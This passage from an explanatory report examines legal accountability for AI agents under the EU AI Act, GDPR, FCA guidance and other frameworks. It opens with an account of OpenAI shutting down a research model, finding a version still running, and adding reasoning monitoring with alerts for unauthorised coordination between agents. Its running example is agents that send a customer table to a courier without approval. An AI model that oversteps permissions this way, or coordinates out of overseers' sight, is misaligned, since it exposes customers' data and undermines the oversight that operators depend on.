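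OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 23 July, staff reported that every workload using the main research model's family had shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but staff found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Even a model's developer may need time to find out where it is being used.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI was still writing rules that specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The proposed reasons for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. OpenAI was also developing a system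 to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

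## What laws and standards require, and who must answer

A company generally has to answer for what its agents do under the laws that already cover its business, such as data protection and employment law. The EU AI Act adds duties on logging and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems and not until December 2027. Most guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary.

### The dates now in force

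The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Papers written before July 2026 may still give the original date.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
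| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system; the European Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

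The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem, because the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems.

Other systems already in use on the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore introduce a hiring system in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years. It is unclear whether replacing the model or adding another agent would count as a significant change.

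### When a team of agents is high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on how many agents it contains. The uses listed in Annex III include recruitment, workforce management, credit assessment and some insurance pricing. Agents that screen job applicants would normally be covered, but agents that write to courier firms would not.

The Act exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. In a team where one agent books interviews, another summarises CVs and a third ranks the candidates, the booking agent might qualify for the exemption by itself. But the ranking depends on what the summarising agent passes on, so it makes more sense to assess the team as one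 system. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to allow this, although it does not mention teams.

The 2026 amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The codes describe which technologies a body is competent to assess, so they do not make every agent high-risk.

### Logging, oversight and the deployer's duties

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. The Act does not specify which data other high-risk systems must record, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*.

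A provider could therefore argue that recording each agent's output is enough. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a log would often lack the detail needed to locate a failure. Article 12 also does not explicitly require records of handoffs or protection against tampering, but it requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably expect this to include records of handoffs when several agents contribute to a decision.

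Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the Act does not require approval of every action. It also sets no minimum share of bad actions that a reviewer must catch, so a company could appoint a trained reviewer who still approves a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

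A deployer is the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk;
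- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities and any importer or distributor;
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them;
- inform workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends recording who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next. An organisation chart would not prove that a company meets the oversight duty. IAPP also says that many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

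### Model provider, system provider and deployer

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties concern the model, not what a customer's agents do with it. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for its design, including logging and oversight, and the deployer is responsible for its use.

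A company can be both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system for its own use. A company that uses a finished hiring product is normally only a deployer. If it builds its own team of hiring agents from a framework and a commercial model, it is probably also a provider. Many business platforms fall between these cases, since the customer chooses the tools, triggers and permissions. The Act gives no simple threshold for when such configuration counts as development.

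A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or putting another system to a high-risk use. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

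The new provider also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for the system, setting out the information and technical access the provider will receive. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if they fail to cooperate or to make such an agreement. However, suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so a company that builds on an open-source framework may have nobody to ask for help. Under the amended Act, as copied in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the original provider keeps its protection for trade secrets even though it has a duty to cooperate.

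The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and systems built on them if the same company or corporate group developed both, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers. If three separate companies supply the model, run the platform and use the agents, an investigation may involve at least two regulators, neither of which starts with all the evidence.

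### The customer table with three companies

Suppose the company in the courier example operates in the EU. It gets its language model from one firm and its orchestration platform from another. It writes the customer-data rule and sets the agents' permissions itself. The agents then send the customer table to the courier firm without approval.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies here, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not, because writing to a courier is not a high-risk use. The company is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the customers' data. The platform company and the model developer are normally processors if they handle the data on its behalf. If the email amounts to a personal data breach, the company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.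 Customers who suffer harm can claim compensation from the company, which may be able to recover a share from a supplier that was partly at fault.

Suppose the company sets up the same agents in 2028 to rank job applicants. If the platform was not sold for this purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. The table compares the two cases.

| | Duties for the courier letter | Duties for ranking applicants | What it can probably see |
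|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | General duties for its model; processor duties | The same, plus a written agreement with the company | The text going into and out of the model, for as long as it keeps this |
| Platform company | Processor duties | The same, plus a written agreement; cooperation unless it ruled out high-risk uses | Handoffs and tool calls, if it hosts the platform |
| Company using the agents | Controller duties | The same, plus the AI Act's duties for providers and deployers | Its policy, permissions, approvals and mail records; the full trace only if the platform provides it |

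The company is the main party accountable in both cases, although it may see less of the run than the platform company. If the platform deletes its traces after 30 days, the company could keep every log under its control for six months and still be unable to reconstruct what happened. It would need to negotiate longer trace storage in the written agreement.

Responsibility is less clear when a supplier's default setting contributes to the failure. Suppose the platform sends every agent's messages to all the others unless the customer changes this, as Microsoft's handoff workflows do. An applicant's medical information reaches the ranking agent, which marks the applicant down. The platform company chose the default, but the regulator would probably turn first to the company that used the agents and left the default on, since it is the provider of the hiring system. Whether it could recover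 money from the platform company would depend on their contract and on how clearly the documentation explained the default.

A similar question arises when an agent does not follow its prompt. Under the GDPR, a processor can be liable if it acts against the controller's lawful instructions. The company's prompt told the agents not to send customer data without approval, but a prompt to a model may not count as an instruction to the firm that supplies the model. The firm could argue that it promised only to process text and did not guarantee that the model would follow the prompt.

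Two rules in Article 25 are also in some tension. A platform company whose terms forbid high-risk uses has no duty to cooperate as the original provider, but the rule on written agreements covers suppliers of tools and services generally and has no such exception. A company that ignored the terms might struggle to get an agreement, and might be safer choosing another platform.

### Guidance written for agents

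On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice and draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and tests in its AI Lab. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA's publication contains 20 short case studies and covers both AI that firms buy from suppliers and AI they build themselves.

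Existing rules bind financial firms, and the publication adds no new ones. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says a firm should be able to state who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for their use. This comes closer to requiring a named owner than Article 26, which requires competent overseers but no single accountable executive. The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI before setting up governance. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, this left gaps in accountability, and weak testing procedures at some firms left gaps in auditability and documentation.

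In separate guidance, the FCA asks firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do (summarised in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). It is also planning a framework for agent identity, delegated authority and accountability (reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). The FCA notes that agents can already transact with other agents. It also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses.

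Many firms will need this guidance. In a Bank of England and FCA survey described in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. These firms do not represent the whole sector.

The framework from Singapore's IMDA is voluntary but deals with multi-agent systems more directly. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to a person, department or supervising agent. It also recommends that organisations divide responsibilities among their own teams and with their suppliers, test agents together as well as separately, and monitor them after deployment.

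NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support voluntary industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is still developing standards, so companies do not yet have a finished one to comply with.

| | Does it bind? | Agent identity | Records | Named owners | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | No specific duty in Articles 12, 14 or 26 | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Competent people to oversee the system | Not mentioned in those articles |
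| FCA publication and related statements | No new rules; existing rules bind | Framework planned | Criticises gaps in documentation | Day-to-day overseer and accountable senior manager | Notes that agents transact with one another |
| Singapore's framework | No | A separate identity for each agent | Logging and monitoring | Responsibilities divided among teams and suppliers | Yes, including joint tests |
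| NIST's initiative | No | A research topic | No requirement | No requirement | Supports protocols for agents to work together |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting problems. A certificate means that an outside auditor found that this system meets the standard's requirements within a stated scope. The standard's list of controls includes event logs and the division of responsibilities with suppliers, but an organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission.

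The certificate does not show that a particular agent follows a policy or that every action passes through a check. The courier company could hold the certificate and still send out the customer table. Its auditor might have confirmed that the company assesses privacy risks and investigates incidents, but not tested the mail agent. A customer who relies on the certificate should find out whether its scope includes the agents, and ask separately for test results. The certificate also does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

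### Rulings so far

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The chatbot only gave information, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its mail agent.

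Suppliers can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies screening software to employers. The judge accepted that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, but did not decide whether it had discriminated.

A third case concerns whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 another US federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet browser agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The order was preliminary, and an appeals court temporarily suspended it. None of these cases required a decision on how to divide responsibility among agents that passed work to one another.

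### Who should bear responsibility

The FCA holds a firm fully responsible for any AI system it uses, even one bought from another company. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises this position as a rule that firms cannot outsource responsibility to vendors or language models. Customers then know whom to hold to account, and firms have a reason to choose suppliers carefully and limit what their agents can do.

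The main objection is that a firm may be unable to inspect or change the part that failed. In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, the industry body TheCityUK does not reject firms' responsibility, but it asks for more clarity where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Supervising one firm at a time also has limits. The Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA's board, concluded that shared AI suppliers create risks across the system, according to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. If many banks use the same model, each could manage its own contract well and still be exposed to the same fault as the others.

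Ropes & Gray (2026) report that in January Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance on senior managers' accountability. The FCA told the committee in October that it was not seeking new powers over AI and would first make full use of those it has.

The EU puts more of the burden on suppliers. Article 25 makes them share information, and a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Several companies can be jointly liable for the same damage. This gives suppliers a reason to fix faults that their customers cannot see. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, not a privacy breach alone, so it would not help the customers whose addresses went to the courier. Suppliers can reasonably object that they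 did not write the customer's policy or choose its agents' permissions. Making them liable for every misuse could lead them to forbid useful applications or raise their prices.

Requiring identities and logs for all agents would make either approach easier to apply. The FCA's planned framework moves toward such a requirement in finance, although the FCA has not yet proposed a general legal one. Besanson proposes translating legal duties such as human oversight into SARC's constraints, but stresses that this would not certify legal compliance, because whoever writes each constraint must still interpret the law correctly.

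Mandatory logs would also cost money and record more about employees and customers, which is hard to justify for an agent that only books meeting rooms. The logs would be of little use in a case like the courier email unless they covered handoffs and where the data came from. An identity for the mail agent would show which agent sent the table, but not whether the company, the platform or the model developer should pay for the harm.
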